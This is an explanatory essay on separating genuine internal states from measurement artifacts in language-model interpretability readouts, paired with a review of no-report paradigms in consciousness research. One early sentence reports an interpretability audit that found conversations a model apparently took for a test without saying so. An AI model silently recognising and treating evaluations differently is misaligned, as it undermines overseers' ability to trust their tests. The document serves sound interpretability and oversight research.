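# Separating Genuine Internal States from Measurement Artifacts in Interpretability Readouts

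## What a readout claims and how an artifact can produce it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains only long lists of numbers, so researchers build tools called readouts that turn those numbers into a label, a ranked list of words or a sentence. Companies already use readouts to check models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using one during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find conversations that the model apparently took for a test without saying so.

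A concept can appear in a readout because the model has worked it out and is computing with it. It can also appear because the model is repeating a word from the text or reacting to a question it was asked, or because the tool introduced it. Readings that mislead in any of these last three ways are measurement artifacts. A "genuine internal state" is a concept the model holds in a form its computation can use. The term implies nothing about whether models are conscious. Consciousness researchers did find a similar problem, though, in that asking people to report an experience changes the brain activity under study.

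### One reading: "Spanish" at a middle layer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short prose passages whose language was obvious but never named. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the study's tool listed the English word "Spanish" among its top three entries at some tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model cuts its text into tokens before doing anything else. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model holds a list of numbers, the activation. Most readouts take theirs from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum, which in simplified notation is

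h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the list of numbers that stands for the token. The a terms come from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the m terms come from a component that transforms what is already at the position. So the activation at a Spanish noun starts as little more than the identity of that noun. The layers then add any information about the passage as a whole, and they can draw it only from earlier words because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, an activation in models of this type depends only on the text up to its own position.

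"The tool showed 'Spanish' at a middle layer" therefore means only that someone applied a procedure to one of these lists of numbers, taken from partway up the stack, and the procedure ranked "Spanish" near the top.

### Kinds of readout

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that identifies language, for example, a researcher collects activations from passages in known languages, labels them by language, and trains the classifier to predict the label. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the language model only supplies the activations, so a probe's success does not show whether the model uses the property.

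A lens is a fixed map from an activation to scores over the model's vocabulary, which people read as a ranked list of words. The "Spanish" reading came from a Jacobian lens, which scores each word by how much the activation would push the model towards outputting it, averaged across many contexts. A lens doesn't need a list of candidate concepts in advance, but each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries that the reader has to combine.

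Sparse autoencoders break an activation into a handful of directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model names each direction after looking at the texts that activate it most. The name is an interpretation, so a direction labeled "Spanish" might also respond to Portuguese.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in sentences. The verbalizer in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answers a question the user types alongside the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version writes a free-form description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Verbalizers can express far more than a word list, but their output can also include claims that have no basis in the activation.

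### What the prompt can supply

The prompt causes every state a model is in, because the model's activations are a function of the tokens it has received. The useful question about "Spanish" is therefore how the prompt put it there.

Copying is the simplest way an artifact can arise. If the word "Spanish" appears in the text, a readout can detect it at that word or at any later position where attention has copied it. The experimenters prevented this by leaving the language's name out of the passages.

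A concept can also appear in a readout because the question calls for it. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the same short passage followed one of two questions. When the question asked for the next word, which the model could get right only by keeping track of the tense, "past" never appeared in the lens over the passage. It did appear when the question asked when the events took place. The model's next word matched the tense, so it had the information either way, and the question caused the label to appear. The question had to come first, because a question after the passage could not have changed the activations over it.

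The same team also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the lens readout partway through the word "crookedly". Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. But on two of the three tasks, just mentioning the concept in the prompt did nearly as much as an instruction to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it had about the same effect as mentioning it. This is a problem for test design, because a stray mention in the background text may be enough to make a concept appear.

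Instructions can also make two readouts of the same activations disagree. When the prompt asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with the lens's share of the signal removed, stayed close to its baseline. Real examples of the imagined properties moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. Someone who saw only the lens could have concluded that the model mistook the JavaScript for Python.

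A reading is a prompt artifact when the wording, the question or an instruction explains it. The state behind it may still be real, since a model asked about tense does represent the tense. The reading counts as an artifact because of the further claim that the model would have represented the same thing without that prompting.

### What the tool can supply

A probe with enough capacity can memorise which training items carry which label instead of learning the model's representation. Belinkov describes experiments in which flexible probes did well even on randomly assigned labels. A probe can also learn something that correlates with the label. If most of the Spanish passages in the training set were about football, a probe for Spanish may be detecting football.

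Some tools favour certain outputs regardless of the activation. The tuned lens, an older relative of the Jacobian lens, learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over an untrained lens came from a constant that it adds to every activation, regardless of the input. A built-in preference can also hide a concept. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that verbalizers built on the open model Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. On one task, the verbalizer's answers were right half the time, no better than chance, but the relative scores it gave "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

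Verbalizers can also fail through what Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. The verbalizer reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from the reconstruction, as any reader of the text could. Given our passage, it might recover a few Spanish words, recognise the language itself, and answer "Spanish" even if the model under study had never identified the language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to distinguish text inversion from a successful readout. The paper used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer built from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% correct with access to the activations, and the same model also averaged 64% when it read only the text.

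A readout tool can invent a plausible detail from the gist of a text, even where no reconstruction is involved. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a chronicle that the text does not mention. A false detail that fits the theme is more dangerous than a wild one because a reader is less likely to check it. All of these are readout artifacts, because the tool's training, capacity or built-in preferences explain the reading.

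### Four claims

People who report that a model "represents" Spanish may have any of four claims in mind, and each has its own rivals.

| Claim | What it asserts about "Spanish" | What else could explain the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | A reader can recover it from the activation | The tool memorised labels, favours the word or invented it |
| Inferred | The model worked it out and did not merely copy it | The word stands in the text, or the tool did the working out |
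| Unprompted | It is there without a question or instruction calling for it | The prompt asked for the concept or mentioned it |
| Used | Later computation depends on it | It is a by-product that later layers ignore |

The claim that a model's activations encode a concept is much weaker than it sounds. Let Z be the language of a passage, X its text and H = f(X) the activations, and let I be mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. Computing H from X cannot add information about Z, so I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;X). If f never sends two texts to the same activations, no information is lost either, and the two sides are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) drew that conclusion for an earlier generation of models, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) goes further, with a method that recovers the exact input from a model's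 internal states. In principle, then, the activations encode everything the text reveals about its language, but they also encode trivial properties such as the number of vowels. Saying that a concept is encoded is informative only if the claim restricts how the concept is read out, for instance by specifying that a linear probe can recover it.

Even with that limit, a concept can be encoded without the model having inferred it. At the model's lowest layer, the activation over "perro" encodes roughly just which word it is. A probe trained there could score well by learning which words are Spanish, even though the model has not yet inferred anything about the passage.

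A model can also infer something that appears in a readout only when the prompt asks for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them at about the right column, so it must have been tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, number tokens appeared at twenty positions. By contrast, "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model only had to continue the passage as when it was asked for the language. That is decent evidence for an unprompted state, though it rests on eight passages.

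Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit includes a case that is in some ways cleaner. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or another language without being asked to. In the five transcripts the team analysed, the verbalizer named the language well before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer might still have been guessing from cues in the text, such as "vodka" in the Russian transcript, and I(Z;H) alone could not have ruled that out. But mentions of Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced it with "champagne". The team later found training data that paired translated English prompts with replies left in the original language, which would explain the behaviour.

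The claim of use can fail even when the other three hold. When the experimenters exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model named French as the passage's language but continued writing fluent Spanish. The reading was equally present in both tasks, but only naming the language depended on it. Continuing a Spanish text still requires some information about its language, so the result applies only to the direction the lens picks out. Other parts of the activation may carry that information.

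Philosophers disagree about how much this dependence on the task matters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform a specified task. The paper objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general and less explanatory. That objection may hold for the word "represents". But the narrower claim that a model uses the information has to name the task, because in the Spanish case the claim is true when the task is naming the language and false when it is continuing the passage.

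The four claims also don't form a sequence in which each implies the one before it. When someone asks for the language, the model uses "Spanish", but not unprompted. A model can also rely on information whose name never appears in the readout, as it did with tense and line length, so an empty reading is poor evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about probes with low accuracy.

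The rival explanations suggest an order of work. The investigator first decides exactly what to claim, because a reading good enough to show that a concept is encoded may be worthless for showing that the model uses it. The prompt should then be written so that it neither names the concept nor asks for it, since later analysis can do little to repair a prompt that does. Next, the investigator checks whether a predictor given only the text does as well as the readout, and then tests the tool, for example on random labels or on a network with random weights. If the reading passes these checks, it is worth intervening by changing the activation directly to see what happens downstream. The investigator asks for the model's own report last, because that request is itself a question that calls for the concept.

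## How consciousness research found that reporting changes the measurement

Researchers who study conscious perception encountered this problem in human subjects. To learn what people were seeing, they had to ask, and answering also produced brain activity. A report confound occurs when researchers mistake activity from preparing or giving a report for activity associated with the experience itself. Since about 2012, several groups have run experiments in which participants did not have to report what they saw, and some well-known "signatures of consciousness" did not appear.

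### Same stimulus, different experience

The basic design is the contrastive method. A researcher repeatedly shows the same stimulus, such as a face so faint that the subject only sometimes notices it. After each trial the subject reports whether the face was there, and the researcher compares brain activity on the "yes" and "no" trials. Because the stimulus was identical, the difference should come from the experience. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews recordings from electrodes inside the human brain. It describes the goal as finding the smallest set of neural mechanisms that together suffice for a particular conscious percept.

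Keeping the stimulus identical is hard. Many older studies hid a picture by flashing a second pattern close to it in time. They changed the timing or duration of that pattern between the visible and invisible trials, so the displays differed as well as the experiences.

In binocular rivalry, what a person sees changes while the images stay the same. The researcher shows one image to the left eye and an incompatible one to the right, for example a face and a taco. People mostly see the face for some seconds, then the taco, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two. Human subjects in *A new no-report paradigm…* (Hesse and Tsao, 2020) reported seeing each image for about eight seconds at a time. A brain area that only processes the input should show no change when the percept flips, so an area whose activity flips with it becomes a candidate for a role in conscious perception.

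Rivalry allows two comparisons. Researchers can compare periods of seeing the face with periods of seeing the taco to look for activity that carries the content of the experience. They can also compare rivalry with a replay, in which the images on the screen actually alternate, to look for activity that causes a switch. Experiments using these two comparisons have given different answers about the frontal lobe.

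For years both comparisons relied on reports. Hesse and Tsao recount that monkeys learned to release a lever to show which image they saw. About 20% of cells in the primary visual cortex followed the reported percept, compared with 90% in the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to objects and faces. *Introspection, attention or awareness?* (Zaretskaya and Narinyan, 2014) describes how scans of people repeatedly showed frontal and parietal activity around the switches. The frontal activity fit global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that content becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain. Rival theories place experience in the sensory areas further back and treat prefrontal activity as something the brain does with an experience it already has.

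### What a button press adds

Suppose a subject presses one button on seeing the face and another on seeing the taco. The subject has to watch for changes, decide which image is present, keep the answer in mind and prepare a finger movement. The decision and the movement differ between the two percepts just as the experience does. In trials where the subject either notices a stimulus or misses it, the contrast is roughly a sum:

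seen − unseen = E + ΔP + ΔC

E is the activity that belongs to the experience, ΔP is any difference in what came before it, and ΔC is any difference in what followed. Keeping the stimulus identical removes the difference in input but leaves all three terms.

Aru and colleagues and de Graaf and colleagues both drew this distinction between prerequisites, correlates proper and consequences in 2012. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a critical review by Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), explains that a prerequisite, such as attention or expectation, makes an experience more likely without being part of it. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* (2018) reports what may be another prerequisite. During rivalry, cells in the medial frontal cortex became active up to two seconds before the subject reported a switch. Some of that lead is the time it takes to press a button.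 But when the experimenters switched the images themselves, the activity began at least half a second later, so during rivalry something was probably building up before the percept flipped.

The consequences of an experience include judging it, remembering it and reporting it. Asking for a report affects what comes before the experience as well as what follows, because a subject who expects a question pays more attention beforehand. The question about tense that made "past" appear in the lens affected a language model in a similar way, because it came before the passage it was about.

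Delaying the button press removes only part of the problem. Stockart and colleagues discuss an experiment in which six patients judged faint striped patterns but could not prepare their responses for the first 650 milliseconds. Prefrontal activity was still stronger for the patterns they saw. The finger movement cannot explain this difference, but the patients could have decided on their answers during the delay, and the electrodes may have picked up that decision.

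Researchers have studied prerequisites less than consequences. In a separate 2012 experiment, Aru and colleagues tested for prerequisites by making pictures easier to see, either by improving the image or by showing patients a clear version beforehand. Both methods raised reported visibility by similar amounts, so activity that tracks the experience should respond to both. Of seven recording sites in the higher visual cortex that responded most strongly to one category of picture, six were affected by image quality and none by prior exposure. The team concluded that these areas lie outside the neural correlate. Stockart and colleagues suggest that prior exposure may have changed only what the patients were willing to report, in which case reporting confounded an experiment designed to detect prerequisites.

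### Reading the percept from the eyes

Researchers can remove the report by replacing it with a physiological sign. *Perceptual Rivalry* (2011) used two such signs to track rivalry: a reflex eye movement and pupil size. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with it and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If the two eyes receive patterns moving in opposite directions, the drift follows the pattern the person currently sees. Pupil size also depends on which image the person sees. If one image is brighter, the pupils narrow while that image dominates.

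Frässle and colleagues (2014) used both signs in a brain-scanning study. Their subjects went through rivalry and replay, sometimes reporting what they saw and sometimes only watching. The team compared rivalry with replay under each condition to measure how much of the difference depended on reporting. Without reports, the difference shrank in the frontal cortex, most of all in the left superior frontal gyrus and in the middle frontal gyri on both sides. They concluded that frontal activity is related to introspection and responding and does not drive the switches.

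*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) describes the loss of frontal activity as near-total, which is probably too strong. Zaretskaya and Narinyan plotted the areas where activity fell against the areas where rivalry studies usually find activity, and the two sets overlapped only partly. Activity in the right inferior frontal cortex, for instance, did not fall significantly. They also suspected that the passive subjects were paying less attention.

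Reflexes have drawbacks too. Hesse and Tsao note that pupil size also varies with arousal and surprise, and that when the eye follows one moving object, that object stays steady on the retina while the other slides past, so the brain's input from the two images differs. They replaced the reflex with an easy task. Each image had a small dot that jumped to one of four positions on every trial, and subjects had to keep looking at the dot. Someone who sees one image generally sees only that image's dot, so the dot they follow indicates which image they see. Six people did this while also reporting what they saw by pressing buttons, and the two measures agreed on 93% of trials on average, ranging from 86% to 98% across subjects.

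Hesse and Tsao then recorded from two monkeys that had never learned to report a percept. They recorded in two face patches, regions of the inferotemporal cortex full of cells that respond to faces. They first identified cells that distinguished the face from the object when the images really alternated. During rivalry, 57% of 348 such cells in the middle patch kept the same preference and followed the percept, as did 73% of 210 cells in the higher patch. Most cells also kept their preference when the researchers swapped the colours of the images and the eyes that received them. The monkeys still had to follow a dot deliberately, but they did this whichever image they saw, so a planned response is a poor explanation for the result.

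In the same recordings, a linear classifier could decode which image the monkey saw from single trials of rivalry with 78% accuracy on average, compared with 95% when the images physically alternated. Hesse and Tsao could also decode the suppressed image from the same cells. So the population encoded the face even while the monkey was apparently seeing the taco, and decoding the face would not have shown which image the monkey saw.

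Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, used a no-report design to study the disputed region. They showed two macaques patterns that drifted up in one eye and down in the other, inferred which direction the monkeys perceived from optokinetic nystagmus, and recorded from 987 units (single neurons or small unsorted groups) in the lower side of the prefrontal cortex. These monkeys had not been trained to report either. Among units that preferred one direction when the patterns alternated physically, 76% fired more on average when the monkeys perceived that direction during rivalry, though the difference was statistically significant in only 40%.

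Together, the units were much more informative. Within a recording session, a classifier identified the direction the monkey saw after a spontaneous switch with 86% accuracy on average, where chance is 50%. Classifiers trained while the patterns physically alternated also worked during rivalry, and vice versa. This transfer is the strongest part of the result because, if the units had registered the input regardless of the percept, a classifier trained on a single visible pattern should have failed when both patterns were present.

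The reflex that revealed the percept also moved the eyes differently for each percept, so the neural activity might have reflected eye movements instead. To test this, the team had the monkeys hold their gaze on a central spot. The units still distinguished the directions, and a classifier trained with free eye movements still worked. In the first half second, the units separated the directions equally well with and without eye movements. Later, they did so more strongly when the eyes could move, so the neurons carry both visual and eye-movement signals. The control used one pattern at a time, so it shows that these neurons carry visual content but doesn't replicate the rivalry result with the eyes still.

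These findings conflict less with those of Frässle and colleagues than they seem to. Frässle and colleagues used a scanner to look for extra activity that accompanies a perceptual switch, while Kapoor and colleagues used an electrode array to look for activity that reflected what the monkey saw. Units that preferred upward motion lay close to units that preferred downward motion on the array, so a scanner that averages over the whole patch could easily miss a change in which units were firing.

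Both eye-based methods still need some reports, because someone first has to check the eye signal against what people report seeing. For the dots, Hesse and Tsao did this in humans and then applied the result to monkeys.

### Making the stimulus irrelevant

Another approach keeps the stimulus easy to perceive but gives the subject a task that doesn't involve it. Pitts (2014) observes that in most earlier studies the critical stimulus was always relevant to the subject's task, so differences between aware and unaware trials may have partly reflected what people did with the stimulus after perceiving it. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* (2014) explains how this approach addresses the problem. People who look at a clearly visible stimulus can easily report it whenever someone asks, so they are presumably conscious of it whether or not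 it matters to their task. Activity that belongs to perceiving the stimulus should then appear in both cases, while activity that appears only when the stimulus matters is more likely to come from using it.

Much of this work concerns the P3b, a positive wave of electrical activity recorded at the scalp. It begins around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is part of a larger response called the P300. Workspace theorists had proposed the P3b as a signature of consciousness, but Cohen and colleagues (2020) found that it disappeared when subjects did not report what they saw. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested whether this was because people see less well when they don't have to report. Their participants' experience of the stimulus was degraded when no report was required, but a second experiment found that this degradation did not affect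 the size of the P3b.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, compared hearing with and without reporting. Twenty people listened to vowels buried in noise, at five loudness levels around the limit of audibility, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the active session, they identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In the passive session, the same sounds played while they answered quiz questions, reacted to a green circle or did nothing in particular.

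Sergent and colleagues needed a sign of hearing that did not depend on asking, and they took it from the variability of the response. Suppose that the late response to a vowel has a high level H when the listener hears it and a low level L when not, each with random variation σ². If a share p of the trials ends up at the high level, the variance across trials is

σ² + p(1 − p)(H − L)²

The variance is greatest when p is one half, at the threshold of hearing, and falls for louder and quieter vowels. If the response instead grows smoothly with loudness, as early sensory responses might, the variance need not peak there. Average responses cannot reveal a split into two levels, called a bifurcation, because both kinds of process can produce the same curve of averages.

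In the active sessions, the peak in variability appeared from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the vowel. The team could assign each trial to the high or low level using brain activity alone, and the assignment predicted whether the listener would report hearing the vowel. In the passive sessions, the P300 vanished but the peak in variability remained. It moved to slightly louder vowels, as expected of people who were not listening closely. Other late activity also continued until about 700 milliseconds, with a different distribution over the scalp. This activity makes the loss of the P300 more convincing, because an insensitive recording would probably have missed it too.

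A classifier trained on active sessions captured nearly all of the late activity in the passive ones, whereas one trained on passive sessions left a good part of the active response unexplained. The active response therefore looks like the passive response with extra activity added. Some of that extra activity came from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements and was active only when there was a task. Activity that seemed to come from the inferior frontal cortex was present in both sessions, but Sergent and colleagues warn that scalp recordings locate activity poorly and that this signal might have spilled over from the temporal lobe.

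### Asking only afterwards

Researchers can also measure the brain's response before the subject knows that a question is coming. Sergent and colleagues did this to a limited extent by interrupting the passive session at random to ask participants what was on their minds. Participants named the sound 19% of the time. Brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the vowel predicted whether they would name it, even though nobody had asked them to judge the sound.

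Pitts and colleagues made the delayed question the centre of the design. They used inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people who were counting passes in a basketball video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The version of Pitts and colleagues, as Duman and colleagues describe it, had three phases:

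1. Participants worked on a distracting task while an unexpected stimulus also appeared. Afterwards the experimenters asked whether they had noticed it, and at least half had not.
2. The same task continued with the same stimulus. The questions had alerted everyone to it, so participants now noticed it although it still had nothing to do with their task.
3. Participants performed a task on the stimulus itself.

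In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, participants who missed the stimulus in the first phase became aware of it in the second, when it was still irrelevant to their task. In the third phase they remained aware of it, and it became relevant. Earlier studies had linked consciousness to two signals, the P3 wave and gamma activity, which is fast rhythmic activity in the scalp recording. Both increased robustly only from the second phase to the third, so Pitts and colleagues attributed them to the task. Duman and colleagues object that participants in the third phase not only report the stimulus but also have a new target and have been working for longer.

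Unlike the eye-based methods, this design relies on each person's direct answer to a question asked after the brain activity of interest has ended. It works only once per person, because afterward the person expects the stimulus. This limit doesn't apply to language models, because researchers can restart a model from the same text as often as they like.

### What disappeared and what remained

The evidence against the P3b as a mark of conscious access is now fairly strong, since it disappeared in both vision and hearing, and under more than one design, when people did not have to report what they perceived. Cohen (2024) also found it absent, along with the sustained pattern of activity that usually accompanies it. An earlier wave over the front and centre of the scalp, at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, remained. Sergent and colleagues, whose results otherwise favour workspace theory, concluded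 that the theory must treat the P300 as a sign of decision-making rather than of conscious access.

Some studies still find activity in the prefrontal cortex when subjects don't report what they perceive. Kronemer (2022) used eye measurements to classify stimuli as perceived or not, and still found large-scale networks associated with perception after removing the signals due to reporting. Stockart and colleagues count this among the studies in which some prefrontal activity remained. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023) decoded individual images from the human prefrontal cortex on trials that needed no response. The subjects did have to check each image against a target category, so the images had some relevance to the task. But the task required only the category, and the recordings also distinguished between images in the same category.

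*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) came out of a collaboration between supporters of rival theories, who agreed in advance on what each result would mean. Each category of picture was relevant to the task at some times and irrelevant at others, and the direction an object faced was never relevant. According to Stockart and colleagues, intracranial recordings from 34 patients let researchers read a picture's category from the prefrontal cortex only briefly after the picture appeared, but from the posterior cortex for as long as it stayed on the screen. This counts against the view that the prefrontal cortex sustains an experience, but it is compatible with the prefrontal cortex having a brief role at the start. The pictures were always clearly visible, so the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious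 processing.

Stockart and colleagues recorded brain activity in 29 patients who saw faint faces in three experiments, one with an immediate button press, one with a delayed response and one with no report. A classifier trained to distinguish seen from unseen faces in the first experiment also worked on the second in every region tested. For the experiment without reports, the team used the strength of the image as a proxy for seeing it, assuming that people see stronger images more often. The classifier distinguished stronger faces from weaker ones in the ventral visual cortex, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

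On its own, that pattern would support the view that frontal activity is mostly about reporting. Stockart and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, partly because each of their electrodes combines the activity of many neurons. In an experiment on touch, another group recorded single neurons in one participant's posterior parietal cortex and found that they responded to the strength of a vibration even when no report was required. Larger electrodes might have missed these responses. Stockart and colleagues find more consistent evidence that the higher visual areas are involved in experience. Signals related to seeing persist there without a report, although it remains unclear whether they are part of the experience or only prepare for it.

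## Why removing the report may not be enough

A no-report design removes the button press, but the subject can still think about what is on the screen or stop paying attention to it. The researcher also has to infer what the subject sees from a substitute sign, such as an eye movement. Critics have raised all of these problems, and most of their objections would apply to any attempt to measure a state without asking about it, whether in a brain or a language model.

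### A sign that researchers checked against reports

Tsuchiya and colleagues made the general case for these designs in *No-Report Paradigms* (2015), arguing that requiring reports had biased decades of research. One objection goes back to a 2016 reply by Overgaard and Fazekas. Researchers trust the substitute signs because they matched earlier reports, but a match shows only that the sign accompanies the experience. If the two occur at different stages of processing, brain activity that goes with the sign may belong to something that comes before or after the experience.

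Some evidence supports this worry. Duman and colleagues cite studies in which pupil size and eye movements changed with events that were not yet conscious. Rivalry can also occur between patterns that people cannot see, so it does not require awareness. Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor (2020), in *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness*, mention that activity in the primary visual cortex alternates between the two eyes' images even under general anaesthesia. Checking a sign more carefully against reports helps only up to a point. When Hesse and Tsao's dots disagreed with the button presses, the comparison could not show which was wrong.

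The defenders' response, *No-Report and Report-Based Paradigms Jointly Unravel the NCC* (Tsuchiya, Frässle and colleagues, 2016), proposes using experiments with and without reports together to find the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Comparing the two helps separate the brain activity involved in reporting from the rest. But if an eye signal runs slightly ahead of the experience, it will probably do so in both kinds of experiment, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

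### The bored monkey

Researchers drop the report to eliminate the judging and remembering that lead up to it. *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (Block, 2019) argues that subjects can still judge and remember when they have nothing to report. If a subject thinks "up" whenever the pattern seems to drift up, activity from the thought will follow the percept just as closely as activity from the experience. Prefrontal recordings that reveal the percept may therefore be picking up thoughts about it.

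Block calls this the bored monkey problem, after animals that spend hours watching patterns go up and down with no task except to look at them. The problem most obviously applies to Kapoor and colleagues' decoding of the percept from the prefrontal cortex. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, who worked on those recordings, reply that to explain the decoding, the monkeys' thoughts would have to be the same from trial to trial and line up with the stimulus each time. They find this unlikely in bored monkeys that had never learned to connect the patterns with an action.

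That makes Block's explanation less probable but doesn't rule it out. A classifier trained on real alternation also worked during rivalry, but this doesn't rule it out either, because a monkey could think "up" in both cases. Cohen, whose 2024 experiment found no P3b without a report, accepts that participants may have silently named or remembered the stimuli, and regards this as a limit of all no-report designs.

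Stray thoughts can add activity, so they weaken any claim that activity which remains without a report belongs to the experience. They are a much weaker explanation for why a signal disappears. If Cohen's participants were thinking about the stimuli and the P3b was still absent, those thoughts don't weaken the case against the P3b.

### Switches that nobody notices

Nobody can stop a subject from thinking, so Block looks for a design in which the thinking does not differ between percepts. He proposes modelling it on a rivalry experiment by Brascamp and colleagues (2015). Each eye saw a cloud of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. The overall motions of the two clouds were at right angles, so the perceived direction changed whenever the other eye became dominant. People easily noticed these switches if the clouds had different colours. If the colours matched, a switch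 looked like one more of the constant changes on the screen, and people detected it about one eighth as often, which was no better than chance.

Brascamp and colleagues also had to show that rivalry still took place when the colours matched. In a separate test, they showed each eye a different number of dots. People's judgements of dot density tended to match one eye's display rather than a blend of the two. In the scanner, switches between clouds of different colours came with extra frontal activity, but the team detected none for switches between clouds of the same colour.

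Block takes this as evidence that frontal activity comes from noticing the change. In the earlier sum, E + ΔP + ΔC, the design would bring ΔC, the difference in consequences, close to zero while leaving E, the difference in experience, in place. Block admits that a scanner may be too coarse to register a change in the direction of some dots, and that electrodes placed directly on the brain might still detect a frontal difference.

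Phillips and Morales (2020), in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, think the difficulty lies in the logic of the design, and better equipment would not remove it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers cannot stop subjects thinking, so at most they can make the thinking equal in two conditions.
2. The thinking will be equal only if the subjects cannot tell the conditions apart.
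3. Conditions that subjects cannot tell apart look the same to them.
4. If the conditions look the same, theories that place experience in the frontal lobe also predict equal frontal activity.

We therefore cannot use equal activity to decide between the theories. The dots change direction ten times in three seconds, so a rivalry switch in that period adds only an eleventh change that looks like the others. Frontal activity could be high throughout, and the comparison would still show no difference.

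Phillips and Morales agree that the result counts against the frontal lobe causing the switches. But an area that does not start a switch may still take part in the experience that follows. Phillips had already made this point about Frässle and colleagues' experiment in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (2018). Subtracting replay from rivalry removes whatever the two have in common, which may include frontal activity that any visual experience needs.

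It is also uncertain whether the experience changed at all. The design works only if people fail to notice the switches, so asking them cannot settle the question. Phillips and Morales consider it possible, though unlikely, that the same-colour switches were completely invisible. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. If people can report whatever they are conscious of, a switch they cannot report is unconscious, and the frontal theories would predict no prefrontal response to it.

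In *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020), Block answers that the two clouds differ in the direction of every dot, so they look different even though people don't notice the difference. They are also hard to think about, because a subject cannot label one of them as they would a face. On reportability, Block had pointed out in the original article that people could report any change on the screen but couldn't tell which changes came from rivalry.

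Block also argues that the causes of a switch and the contents of the experience are linked. During rivalry, the neurons that represent one image gradually weaken and those that represent the other take over. If the prefrontal cortex held the contents, its activity during a rivalry switch should therefore differ from its activity during an ordinary change in the dots. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues respond that the competition could take place in sensory areas, with the prefrontal cortex reflecting only the outcome.

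Block is probably right that the displays give people little to think about. But the argument also assumes that an experience can change without the person being able to tell. The two sides disagree about whether that can happen, so the experiment cannot persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

### Subjects who drift off

Duman and colleagues worry more about whether passive subjects are still attending to the stimulus than about what they think of it. Watching a display with no task is dull, and bored people's attention drifts between the display and their own concerns. A passive session therefore differs from a reporting session in much more than the report, and its lower frontal activity may reflect disengagement. In Frässle and colleagues' study, the middle frontal gyrus was one of the areas where the difference shrank. Duman and colleagues note that networks in this area are also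 linked to thinking about one's own future, a common subject of daydreams.

Block had set mind-wandering aside because it does not correlate with either percept and so cannot produce a systematic error. This reasoning works for comparing two percepts within a passive session, as in Kapoor and colleagues' recordings. It fails for comparing a reporting session with a passive one, as Frässle and colleagues did, because people's minds are likely to wander more in the passive session. A task that keeps people looking without asking what they see partly solves this problem, and Duman and colleagues concede that Hesse and Tsao's moving dots avoid it.

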